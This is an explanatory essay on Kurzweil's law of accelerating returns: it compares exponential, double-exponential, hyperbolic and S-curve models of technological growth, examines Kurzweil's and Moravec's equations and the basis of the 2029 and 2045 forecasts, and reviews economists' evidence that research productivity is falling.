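# Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and whether technological growth is exponential, super-exponential or bounded

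## Exponential, super-exponential and bounded growth defined

The law of accelerating returns is the thesis of the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil that technology speeds its own improvement. Each generation of tools helps people build the next, so progress accelerates. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, applied the idea to subjects ranging from the evolution of cells to the price of computers. He expects it to lead, around 2045, to what he calls the Singularity, when change becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. Whether he is right depends largely on whether technology's growth rate stays the same, rises or eventually falls.

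Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, published as a book chapter in 2013, surveys the mathematical models proposed for technological growth. Four views of that growth recur. Kurzweil holds that the growth rate itself rises exponentially but stays finite at every date. Many economists model technology as growing at a constant percentage rate. Others, including the economist Michael Kremer, have built models in which technology feeds back on itself so strongly that the equations reach infinity at a finite date. The forecaster Theodore Modis holds that growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

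Sandberg counts nine meanings of the word "singularity", including accelerating change, machines that design better machines, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. Only one of the nine is literally infinite progress in a finite time, and he notes that few people, if any, find it plausible. Kurzweil writes that growth rates remain finite, "albeit extraordinarily large", so his Singularity is not a finite-time singularity, the mathematical term for the date at which an equation's solution becomes infinite.

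### Growth rates, doubling times and Moore's law

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time, such as 2% a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. Growth is exponential when the growth rate is constant, which makes the doubling time constant too. The doubling time is 35 years at 2% a year, about ten years at 7%, and two years at 41%. If the growth rate rises over time, so that each doubling tends to come sooner than the last, the growth is super-exponential.

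Charts of technological growth usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and each factor of ten is one order of magnitude. Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale. Super-exponential growth curves upward, and growth approaching a limit flattens.

Kurzweil cares most about price-performance, the computing speed that a unit of inflation-adjusted money buys, which he measures in instructions per second per $1,000. People often confuse it with Moore's law, which concerns the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore, who then directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that putting more components on one chip makes each of them cheaper, until so many chips come out faulty that the saving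 disappears. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and forecast 65,000 by 1975.

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore had made his forecast by drawing a line through only five points, covering the years 1959 to 1964. The forecast still held up, and in 1975 he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years. Over ten years, a quantity grows 1,024-fold if it doubles annually, but only 32-fold if it doubles every two years. The engineer Carver Mead gave the rule its name, and chip makers came to treat it as a schedule to keep, which made it partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore's law is an exponential trend in one technology, not a law of nature. It alone doesn't show how price-performance has changed, because that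 also depends on computer design and other improvements.

### One equation for growth without a ceiling

Let x be the level of some technology and t the time. The amount by which x increases per unit of time is dx/dt. A simple way to express feedback is to let that amount depend on the level already reached:

dx/dt = x^a

Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, which is x^(a − 1). Everything then turns on the exponent a.

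With a = 1, the growth rate is constant and x grows exponentially, as e^t if it starts at 1. With a below 1, x still increases without limit, but its growth rate falls. For example, x grows roughly as the square of time when a = 1/2 and in a straight line when a = 0. With a above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means the growth rate rises with x and x becomes infinite at a finite date.

Even when a is only slightly above 1, x becomes infinite in a finite time. If a = 1.1, the first doubling takes 0.670 units of time, and each later doubling takes 93.3% as long as the one before, because the proportional growth rate rises with x. The times of these infinitely many doublings add up to 10. The solution is (10/(10 − t))^10, which is undefined at t = 10.

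The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through the general case while discussing the question with Kurzweil. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and obtained (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 puts the singularity at t = 1, an exponent of 1.1 at t = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. The singularity comes later as the exponent approaches 1, but it still occurs at a finite time for any exponent above 1.

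Sandberg reports that the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen took this as a reason to accept only a = 1. They required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 breaks the first requirement and an exponent below 1 breaks the second, so only exponential growth meets both. Sandberg objects that a model of technology does not have to hold for all time. An equation with a singularity can describe a long stretch of growth well and fail shortly before the date when it predicts infinite knowledge, as factors outside the model begin to dominate. The objection seems right, and it also applies to exponential models, which stop fitting once growth meets a limit.

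### Faster than exponential, yet always finite

The equation dx/dt = x^a leaves no room for Kurzweil's own answer, since every exponent above 1 ends in infinity. A different feedback does leave room for it:

dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)

Here ln x is the natural logarithm of x, which grows very slowly as x grows. The growth rate is 1 + ln x, which equals e^t along the solution x = e^(e^t − 1). The growth rate itself therefore grows exponentially, which is the definition of double-exponential growth. x soon becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

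Moravec found that squaring the term 1 + ln x in the rule dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) is enough to produce a singularity. The solution becomes e^(t/(1 − t)), which goes to infinity at t = 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a general test for any rule dx/dt = f(x). Growing by a small step dx takes time dx/f(x), so there is a singularity exactly when the sum of these times, from the starting level to infinity, is finite. Starting from x = 1, the sum is 10 for f(x) = x^1.1 and infinite for f(x) = x(1 + ln x).

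A rising growth rate is therefore not enough to show that a singularity is coming. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a measure that grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is super-exponential but never becomes infinite.

### Growth with a ceiling

An S-curve, or logistic curve, needs a term that holds growth back as x approaches a ceiling K:

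dx/dt = x(1 − x/K)

The relative growth rate is 1 − x/K. While x is a tiny fraction of K, this rate is almost 1, and x grows almost exactly like e^t. When x reaches half of K, the rate has halved, and after that the amount added per unit of time shrinks. Growth nearly stops as x approaches K. In Sandberg's version for knowledge, K is everything there is to find out, and discoveries get harder to make as fewer remain.

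### Four curves from one starting point

The table shows four quantities that start at x = 1 with the same growth rate. The double exponential is a slowed version, dx/dt = x(1 + 0.1 ln x), because the original would reach about 10^64 by t = 5. The S-curve has a ceiling of 10,000.

| Time t | S-curve, K = 10,000 | Exponential, a = 1 | Double exponential, slowed | Hyperbolic, a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
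| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 7.38 | 7.39 | 9.15 | 9.31 |
| 5 | 146 | 148 | 657 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 4,476 | 8,103 | 2.2 million | 10 billion |
| 10 | 6,878 | 22,026 | 29 million | infinite |

For a technology that starts out doubling every two years, one unit of time in the table is about 2.9 years, and the date when the quantity becomes infinite is 29 years after the start.

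At t = 1 each quantity has nearly tripled, but the highest is only about 5% above the lowest. Ordinary measurement error could hide that gap. The curves are even harder to tell apart because a forecaster also has to estimate the starting growth rate from the same data. An exponential with a growth rate of 1.054 instead of 1 passes through 2.87 at t = 1, just as the hyperbolic curve does. By t = 5 the hyperbolic quantity is about seven times the exponential one, but the S-curve is still within 2% of the exponential, and you can't tell from its path so far where the ceiling is. With a ceiling of a million instead of 10,000, the figure at t = 5 would be 148 instead of 146.

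Statisticians know the problem from biology and epidemiology. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) treats an exponential as a good approximation of a logistic curve while a population is far below its ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) explains that the early part of an S-curve holds a lot of information about the initial growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point, so slight noise in the first measurements makes both very uncertain. For epidemics, fits become reliable only after new cases have peaked.

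*Forecasting* (2020) reports that some forecasters trust no estimate of a ceiling made before the curve reaches its midpoint. In the table, the midpoint comes at t = 9.2, when x has already grown 5,000-fold. *Forecasting* also warns that fitting programs tend to make an S-curve flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, so the estimated ceiling is likely to be too low. A good fit to an exponential is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling exists, and even an S-curve that fits well gives only weak evidence of where the ceiling is.

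More data help, but they don't remove the difficulty for the unbounded shapes, because whether growth ends in a singularity depends on how the feedback behaves at levels nobody has yet reached. Choosing between the shapes requires a reason, apart from the curve itself, to expect the growth rate to rise or fall. Sandberg suggests looking for feedback loops with increasing returns, because in the models he surveys even small increasing returns can produce radical growth.

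### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so each stretch of the curve is an exact copy of every other at a different size. The curve therefore has no real turning point, although on an ordinary scale it seems to run flat for a long time and then turn sharply upward. People call this apparent turn the "knee" of the curve and often try to date it.

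The apparent bend, or knee, in an exponential curve depends on where the chart ends, so each generation of readers sees it in the recent past. If a chart of e^t ends at t = 10, the curve reaches 22,026, and the value at t = 5 is less than 1% of that height and looks like zero. If the chart ends at t = 5, the same value is at the top and the curve appears to shoot up just before it. Wherever the chart ends, the curve passes one tenth of its full height 2.3 units before the right-hand edge, which is between six and seven years for a quantity that doubles every two years. A chart of that quantity drawn in 1990 would seem to bend around 1983, and one drawn in 2020 around 2013.

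Kurzweil sometimes writes as if an exponential curve had distinct flat and steep phases. He describes early exponential trends as "so flat" that they look like no trend, and the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", a phrase that Modis and other critics could object to. A pure exponential has no such phase, because where it looks steep depends on the scale of the graph. Rescaling the graph doesn't change the date at which a hyperbolic curve becomes infinite or the date of an S-curve's midpoint.

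Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, whether fast or slow, although people also use "exponential" loosely to mean "fast". Sandberg cites Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled about every 909 years in the farming era, which is exponential growth too slow for anyone living through it to notice. A quantity can also grow quickly for years without growing exponentially, if its percentage growth rate varies.

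Even when used precisely, "exponential" describes a measure of a technology rather than the technology itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

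## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its mathematics

In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil recalls that during the 1990s he collected data on information technologies and tried to find equations that would describe their apparent acceleration. The resulting law combines a verbal explanation of why technology speeds up, which has changed little since 1999, with a mathematical model of how fast it does so, which Kurzweil has revised. The model's main result, a growth rate that rises forever without reaching infinity, depends on assumptions that are not part of the verbal explanation.

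### Two feedback loops

Kurzweil stated the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) in terms of order and chaos. He argued that as order in an evolving system increases, the time between its important events gets shorter. Edward Rothstein, who discussed the book in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), found this claim more startling than Kurzweil's predictions about computers, because it makes the pace of change independent of any particular material or invention. Rothstein thought it would change how people must think about technology, if someone could formalize it.

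Kurzweil's 2001 essay comes closer to a mechanism by describing two feedback loops. In the first, people use the best methods of one stage to create the next, as engineers do when they design new computers with existing ones. In the second, success attracts resources. As computers become more cost-effective, people spend more on improving them. He attributes the rise in the growth rate itself to this second loop. He considers biological evolution an earlier case of the same process, in which DNA recorded what had worked and so made later evolutionary "experiments" faster.

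In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives a shorter version of the law, in which information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. This version includes only the first loop, which by itself produces ordinary exponential growth, as the equations below show.

### Five paradigms of computing

Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean one technical method of performing a function. To show that the growth of computing doesn't depend on any single method, he plotted the price-performance of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which belong to five paradigms. The first is electromechanical calculators, which were used in the 1890 and 1900 US censuses. The second is relay machines, such as the British wartime code-breaker Robinson, and the third is vacuum-tube computers, such as the one CBS used to predict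 Eisenhower's election. The fourth is transistor machines, which were used in the first space launches, and the fifth is integrated circuits, which are used in personal computers. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm, but the trend began several decades before integrated circuits.

Kurzweil expected the machines' price-performance to follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but found that it curved upward. He estimated that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year around 2000. These doubling times correspond to annual growth rates of 26%, 41% and 100%.

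Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve. He predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that circuits built in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes, would take over. In an interview with Edge in the early 2000s, he said he expects a successor to arrive on time because the pressure to research the next paradigm increases when engineers can see the end of the current one. That pressure is a good reason to expect people to search for a replacement, but a weaker reason to expect them to find one. Mainstream processors in 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits.

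*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the resulting picture as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last. Whether such a cascade is exponential depends on timing. Suppose each paradigm improves price-performance a thousandfold before it levels off. If every paradigm lasts 20 years, the long-run doubling time is two years and growth is exponential. If successive paradigms last 20, 10 and 5 years, the doubling time falls from two years to one year to six months. A ten-year gap between paradigms would cancel the gain from shortening a paradigm by ten years. The succession of S-curves therefore restates the acceleration, without explaining it, as a claim about how quickly new paradigms arrive and how much each improves price-performance.

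In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the overall rate of progress, which he equates with the rate of paradigm shifts, was doubling every decade, so the interval between shifts was halving. He concluded that the twenty-first century would produce as much progress as about 20,000 years at the rate of 2000. A steady doubling every decade gives about 14,800 years, and Kurzweil's figure is higher partly because he thinks the doubling is speeding up. But if every shift brought the same proportional gain, the growth rate of computing would also double every decade. In his own data for computing, his best-measured example, that rate only tripled between the period before 1950 and 2000, a far slower acceleration than he claims for technology as a whole.

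The usual objection to extrapolating an exponential is that growth runs out of resources. Rabbits released in Australia, for example, multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that the resources behind an evolutionary process are relatively unbounded. One is the process's own growing order, in the form of the better tools that each stage provides for the next. The other is the chaos of the environment, which supplies new options through mutations in biology and through human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. In the *Information Technology Symposium* he conceded that the process would break down if no chaos remained, though he considered all of life and technology insignificant beside the disorder around it. He accepts that matter and energy can support only a limited amount of computation, but expects this limit to become relevant only after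 this century.

The reply is more convincing for ideas than for the other resources computing needs, such as money, factories and electricity. Kurzweil's second feedback loop relies on growing supplies of these resources. In his equations, spending is the resource that makes the growth rate rise, and it is clearly bounded.

### From knowledge to a double exponential

The model has three main quantities. V is the computing speed that a unit of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil assumes that computing speed is proportional to knowledge, and that new knowledge appears at a rate proportional to computing speed:

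V = c1·W

dW/dt = c2·V

The constants c1 and c2 set the strength of each link. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1·c2·W, so W and V both grow exponentially at the constant rate c1·c2. Better computers help people build better computers, but in this model that feedback does not raise their percentage growth rate.

To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N, the amount spent on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially. New knowledge now depends on both the number of machines people can afford and the power of each:

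N = c3·e^(c4·t)

dW/dt = c2·N·V = c1·c2·c3·e^(c4·t)·W

In 2001 Kurzweil gave the solution as V = a·(b^(c·t))^(d·t) and mistakenly called it a double exponential. Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so (b^(c·t))^(d·t) equals b^(c·d·t²). The growth rate of this expression rises by a constant amount each year, whereas that of a double exponential rises by a constant factor.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil's appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, puts this right. Dividing the last equation by W gives the growth rate, c1·c2·c3·e^(c4·t), which rises exponentially. Adding up that growth from time 0 gives

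W = W0·exp[(c1·c2·c3/c4)·(e^(c4·t) − 1)]

where W0 is the starting level. This is a true double exponential and is finite at every date. Kurzweil's printed version omits the −1, which changes only the constant in front.

In the corrected algebra, the acceleration comes from growth in spending, N. If N were constant, the model would produce an ordinary exponential. The equations make N a function of time alone, with no explanation of why it grows.

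The model also predicts that the growth rate, which equals c1·c2·N, should rise in proportion to spending, but Kurzweil doesn't test this. In his fitted curve for the twentieth century, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. Spending on computing rose far more, from the cost of some tabulating machines to about a trillion dollars a year by the appendix's own figure. Most of the extra money must have produced much less new knowledge per dollar than the model implies. Replacing N with a small power of N would make the model consistent with the fitted curve. If spending grew a millionfold, the power would have to be about 0.09. Growth would still be double-exponential as long as spending grew exponentially, but it would accelerate much less for each extra dollar.

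The fitted curve itself is separate from this derivation. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, it reads

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's formula gives 0.00001 calculations per second in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. The doubling time shrinks from 4.1 years to 1.2 years over that century and would reach about four months in 2100. Kurzweil chose the formula's numbers to match twentieth-century machines, so that match does not independently confirm the model, and only later prices can test it.

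### Moravec's singularity and Kurzweil's reply

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already argued, without equations, that accelerating technology would end in a singularity. Fisher and Severini trace his first published statement of this to 1983. They find three mechanisms in his 1993 paper for NASA: constant acceleration, an explosion of machine intelligence, and a desire for competitive advantage that would keep people from stopping. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) looked for simple assumptions that would mathematically lead to a singularity.

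His main change concerns the link between knowledge and computers. In Kurzweil's equation V = c1·W, every addition to knowledge adds the same amount of speed. Moravec let every addition multiply speed by the same factor:

V = e^W

If a better sorting algorithm halves the work a program has to do, and a better circuit doubles the number of components that fit in a given space, together they make the computer four times as good. Kurzweil agrees that independent innovations multiply one another's effects, so he calls his own assumption conservative, but that assumption determines whether the model ends in a singularity.

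Moravec worked through three cases, choosing units in which all the constants are 1. If a fixed number of people make discoveries at a steady pace, W = t and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers make all the discoveries, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t, which becomes infinite at t = 0. In the case he considered most realistic, people keep working at the same pace while computers contribute more and more:

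dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

This also becomes infinite at t = 0, but long before then it is almost identical to e^t. Suppose computer speed doubles every two years while people do nearly all the work. Speed would be less than 1% above an ordinary exponential trend fourteen years before the singularity, and about 55% above it three years before. An observer with good data could therefore see decades of apparently steady growth and have almost no warning of the singularity.

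Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and searching a growing store of it may take more and more computation. He tried weaker versions, such as V = e^√W, and still got a singularity. Growth slowed to an exponential only at V = W, which is Kurzweil's assumption. Moravec then supposed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power is then W², and with a steady human contribution the solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. In 2003 he showed that any exponent of W above 1 produces a singularity.

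In Kurzweil's second feedback loop, people devote more resources to computing because computing has become more effective. Taken literally, this means that spending N depends on computing power V, not just on time. If N is proportional to V, then dW/dt is proportional to W², and knowledge W becomes infinite at a finite date. The same happens if N grows as any positive power of V, however small. Kurzweil's model stays finite because its equations make spending grow on a fixed schedule, without the feedback he describes in words.

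*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* takes up the possibility of a singularity. Kurzweil shows there that a rule such as dW/dt = C^W, with C above 1, leads to infinite knowledge at t = 1/ln C, and that even "the modest" dW/dt = W² has a singularity. He prefers a rule with a weaker feedback:

dW/dt = W + W·ln W

Its solution is the double exponential W = e^(e^t − 1) when W starts at 1. The appendix gives e^(e^t), which solves dW/dt = W·ln W instead, but the error doesn't affect the shape of the growth. The rule is equivalent to letting spending rise as 1 + ln W, so knowledge again feeds back into resources, but just weakly enough that W doesn't become infinite in finite time.

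Kurzweil defends the logarithm as a network effect. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, proposed that the value of a network with n members is proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because the Internet doesn't become twice as valuable to one user when it doubles in size. He estimates the value to each user as log n, which makes the total n·log n. His criticism of Metcalfe is reasonable, but it doesn't establish the logarithm. When a network grows from one million members to two million, ln n and n^0.07 both rise by 5.0%, so data on networks of this size couldn't distinguish them. Yet as feedback in a growth equation, the logarithm keeps knowledge finite forever, while n^0.07 makes it infinite within a finite time. The value of a network to its users is also a different quantity from the rate at which they discover new ways to build computers.

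Kurzweil also objects that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite. This is a good reason to think that no hyperbolic equation holds all the way to its singularity, but growth could still be hyperbolic before that point, as Sandberg points out in defending such models. Finite matter and energy would also stop double-exponential growth, although the equation for that growth doesn't reach infinity at a particular date.

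In his discussion with Moravec, Kurzweil also argued that exponential gains in computing often produce only linear gains in knowledge. This is his most substantial argument, because it can lead to his conclusion even from Moravec's premise that innovations multiply computing speed (V = e^W). Suppose each tenfold increase in computing speed adds the same fixed amount to the yearly output of knowledge, so that dW/dt = 1 + ln V. Since ln V = W, knowledge grows exponentially and computing speed grows double-exponentially, without reaching infinity in finite time. Computing speed then follows dV/dt = V + V·ln V, which is Kurzweil's preferred equation with V in place of W.

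The returns do have to be that low, however. If a tenfold increase in computing speed made research only 26% more productive, so that the output of knowledge grew as V^0.1, then dV/dt would equal V^1.1 and V would still become infinite at t = 10. Examples from particular fields can't easily settle which description is right, because the same record can be linear in one unit and exponential in another, as with the ratings of chess programs. Knowledge in general has no agreed unit.

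In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil also writes that the trends to date match a double exponential. But a double exponential and a hyperbolic curve can be almost identical in their early stages, so the match is weak evidence against a singularity. The disagreement is about how much additional knowledge a given increase in computing power yields when computers do most of the research, which nobody could measure directly before AI could do research.

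### How Kurzweil reaches 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's two famous dates rest on different arguments. The first is 2029, when he expects a computer to pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from people by exchanging text messages with them. He made the prediction in 1999 and later bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that it would come true, under rules that Kurzweil describes as much harder than those of other versions of the test.

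In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2005 he used 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10^19 for one that reproduces the detailed behaviour of every neuron. His fitted curve reaches 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 around 2023 and 10^19 around 2031. A thousandfold error in the brain estimate would therefore move the date when $1,000 of computing matches the brain by less than ten years, as Kurzweil points out in general terms. With a constant doubling time of sixteen months, the same error would move it by about 13 years. After 2000, the curve also assumes a kind of calculation suited to neural networks, which he counts as at least 100 times cheaper than conventional computing.

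Kurzweil acknowledges that hardware alone isn't enough. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his reasoning by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, describes how he expected the software to be developed. He argued that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of brain scans were doubling in size about as often, and researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. He therefore expected engineers to understand the brain well enough to copy its methods by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts objects that he never compares this progress with hardware progress or measures it in years, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time.

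Kurzweil derived the 2029 date from an argument about brain scanning, but he credits the advances up to 2024 that made it look plausible to new algorithms, large amounts of data and cheaper computing. He notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected human-level AI in the 2040s or 2050s while he was drafting the book, but had moved to 2029 by May 2022. Their shift shows that the date had become a mainstream estimate, but it lends less support to the brain-scanning argument. His broader expectation that cheap computing would make capable AI possible has held up much better.

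For 2045 the calculation concerns the computing power of all humanity. AI Impacts reconstructs it as follows:

1. Ten billion people at 10^16 calculations per second each have a combined capacity of 10^26.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second, and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new computers will provide at least 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all human brains.
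3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. Each year's new computers will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
4. Kurzweil judges that the first of these milestones would not transform human capability profoundly enough to count as the Singularity, and that the second would.

AI Impacts finds no clear reason for setting the threshold at a factor of a billion. That factor might give an upper bound on when disruption should have occurred, but it doesn't explain why matching all human brains in the early 2030s wouldn't already be disruptive. The calculation should also compare existing brains with all computers in use, not just those produced in one year. This matters little if computers last only a few years. The arbitrary threshold is a more serious problem because the date depends on it.

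The 2045 projection also depends on acceleration. For price-performance to rise from 10^17 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2030 to 10^26 in 2045, it would have to double every six months. The upper end of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s, 10^29 calculations per second of new computing a year, implies 10^20 per $1,000. Even from there, price-performance would have to double every nine months. His fitted curve rises slightly more slowly, reaching 10^26 in 2049.

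In 2024, however, Kurzweil put the doubling time at about sixteen months, which agrees with his statement that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing that year as in 2005. At a constant sixteen months, and with spending steady at a trillion dollars, the billionfold mark would come around 2057 starting from the upper end of his range, or around 2070 starting from the lower end. By 2045, new computing would have grown about 2,400-fold from its 2030 level, which is still a huge increase but far below what he calculated in 2005.

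Predicting dates by extrapolating curves has a long history. Fisher and Severini point to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended it to human thought and predicted that technological progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil has far better data and proposes a mechanism. But like Adams, he turns a measured trend into a law of history, which he extends back to the formation of atoms and forward to intelligence filling the universe. Critics have called this a religious argument. His equations don't show that this future is inevitable, because they describe what happens only if spending keeps growing and the constants don't change.

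### His statements since 2024

Kurzweil has kept both dates, but he now describes the underlying trend as less steep. His 2024 book shows the price-performance of computing from 1939 to 2023 as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. On the radio programme Science Friday, he called it "an absolutely straight line" and said that the exponential gain had been the same every year for 81 years. A straight line on that scale means a constant growth rate, whereas in 2001 he emphasized that the line was curved. If the later description is right, the exponential growth of spending has had no visible effect on the rate, and the growth of computing fits the first version of his model, in which knowledge and computing power feed each other.

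Kurzweil's idea of the Singularity has also become more personal. His 2005 calculation compares the world's yearly production of computers with all human brains. In an October 2025 lecture at MIT, reported in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he described people who have fully merged with AI and whose intelligence expands a millionfold by 2045. He expects molecule-sized robots to enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to remote computers. He also said people don't appreciate that "the rate of progress is accelerating". That can mean that the growth rate is rising, or only that each year adds more than the year before, which is true of any exponential growth.

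Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, is now more cautious than those of some of his peers. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him from the *Moonshots* podcast, where he contrasted his date with Elon Musk's forecast of 2026. Kurzweil thought that 2026 would bring many things resembling artificial general intelligence but that they wouldn't convince people, and that 2027 or 2028 was possible. In November 2026, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* quoted him describing AI as a way for humans to expand who they are. He predicted that this expansion would be exponential but gave no date or growth rate.

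## The case for a constant rate of growth

Income per person in the United States has grown at close to 2% a year since about 1870. At that rate, it rises nearly twentyfold in 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, but none moved the growth rate far from 2% for long. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, report that real US output per person rose 143% between 1970 and 2019, or 1.8% a year. On this record, technology as a whole grows exponentially in the strict sense, at a constant rate, and computing is a faster-growing exception.

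The steady growth rate is puzzling because the number of researchers has risen many times over. If each researcher still added as much to the growth rate as before, growth should have sped up. Economists who defend the constant rate therefore argue that research effort has risen roughly as fast as the effort needed for each further percentage point of progress.

### Jones's model of ideas

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which growth is proportional to research effort, so that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate for good. In the mid-1990s Charles Jones pointed out that effort had increased enormously without any such result. He proposed a model in which ideas become harder to find:

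growth rate of A = E^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some of them make the same discoveries.

When effort is constant, this reduces to dx/dt = x^a with a = 1 − β, apart from a constant factor. Romer's model has β = 0. If β = 0 and effort grows exponentially, the result is Kurzweil's 2005 model, with E as spending on computing. Kurzweil and Jones can therefore use the same equation, and both assume growing effort. Their disagreement is over whether β is zero or positive.

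Suppose effort grows at a constant rate n, and call the growth rate of technology g. For g to stay constant, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. E^λ grows at the rate λn and A^β at the rate βg, so

g = λn/β

Growth tends towards λn/β from either side. If g is above this rate, A^β grows faster than E^λ and g falls, and if g is below it, g rises. The growth rate follows the logistic equation dg/dt = g(λn − βg), so it levels off. Any β above zero eventually turns Kurzweil's acceleration into constant growth, but a very small β makes the final rate very high, and growth could speed up for a long time before reaching it.

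If the number of researchers stops growing, n and the long-run growth rate are both zero. Technology still improves without limit, but more and more slowly. If growth starts at a rate g0, the rate after t years is g0/(1 + βg0·t). The share of the population doing research can't exceed 100%, so research effort can't grow faster than the population forever unless researchers keep getting more capable or AI systems take over some of their work.

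By 2018, in an interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, Romer himself agreed that Jones was probably right about the need for some kind of diminishing returns.

### Research productivity in chips, crops and medicine

Defenders of Romer's approach replied to Jones that a growing economy makes more kinds of products, so total research can rise while the research on each product stays the same. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this on individual products in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided each technology's growth rate by the research effort spent on it to get its research productivity. They measured effort by spending on research and development, adjusted for researchers' wages so that it counts people rather than dollars. If the defenders were right, research productivity would be constant within each product.

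Computer chips are their clearest case. The number of transistors on a processor doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a steady 35% a year when continuously compounded (41% from one year to the next). The number of researchers needed for each doubling rose more than 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or about 6.7% a year.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the output of crop research as the percentage growth of yields. Yields rose by a roughly constant amount each year, so their percentage growth slowly fell while research on them expanded. For medicine, the paper counts the years of life gained as fewer people died of particular diseases. Research productivity for heart disease and several kinds of cancer fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.3. For the US economy as a whole, it fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. The paper concludes that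 the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

β varies widely across these results. With λ = 1, β is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of technology. For chips, 6.7% divided by 35% gives about 0.19, so each doubling of the transistor count raised the number of researchers needed for the next by only 14%. For the whole economy, a doubling of effort every 13 years is growth of 5.3% a year. If technology grows at 2%, β is about 2.7, and each doubling of technology raises the required effort more than sixfold. Effort grew at similar rates in both cases, so chips improved much faster mainly because ideas for improving them ran out more slowly relative to the progress made.

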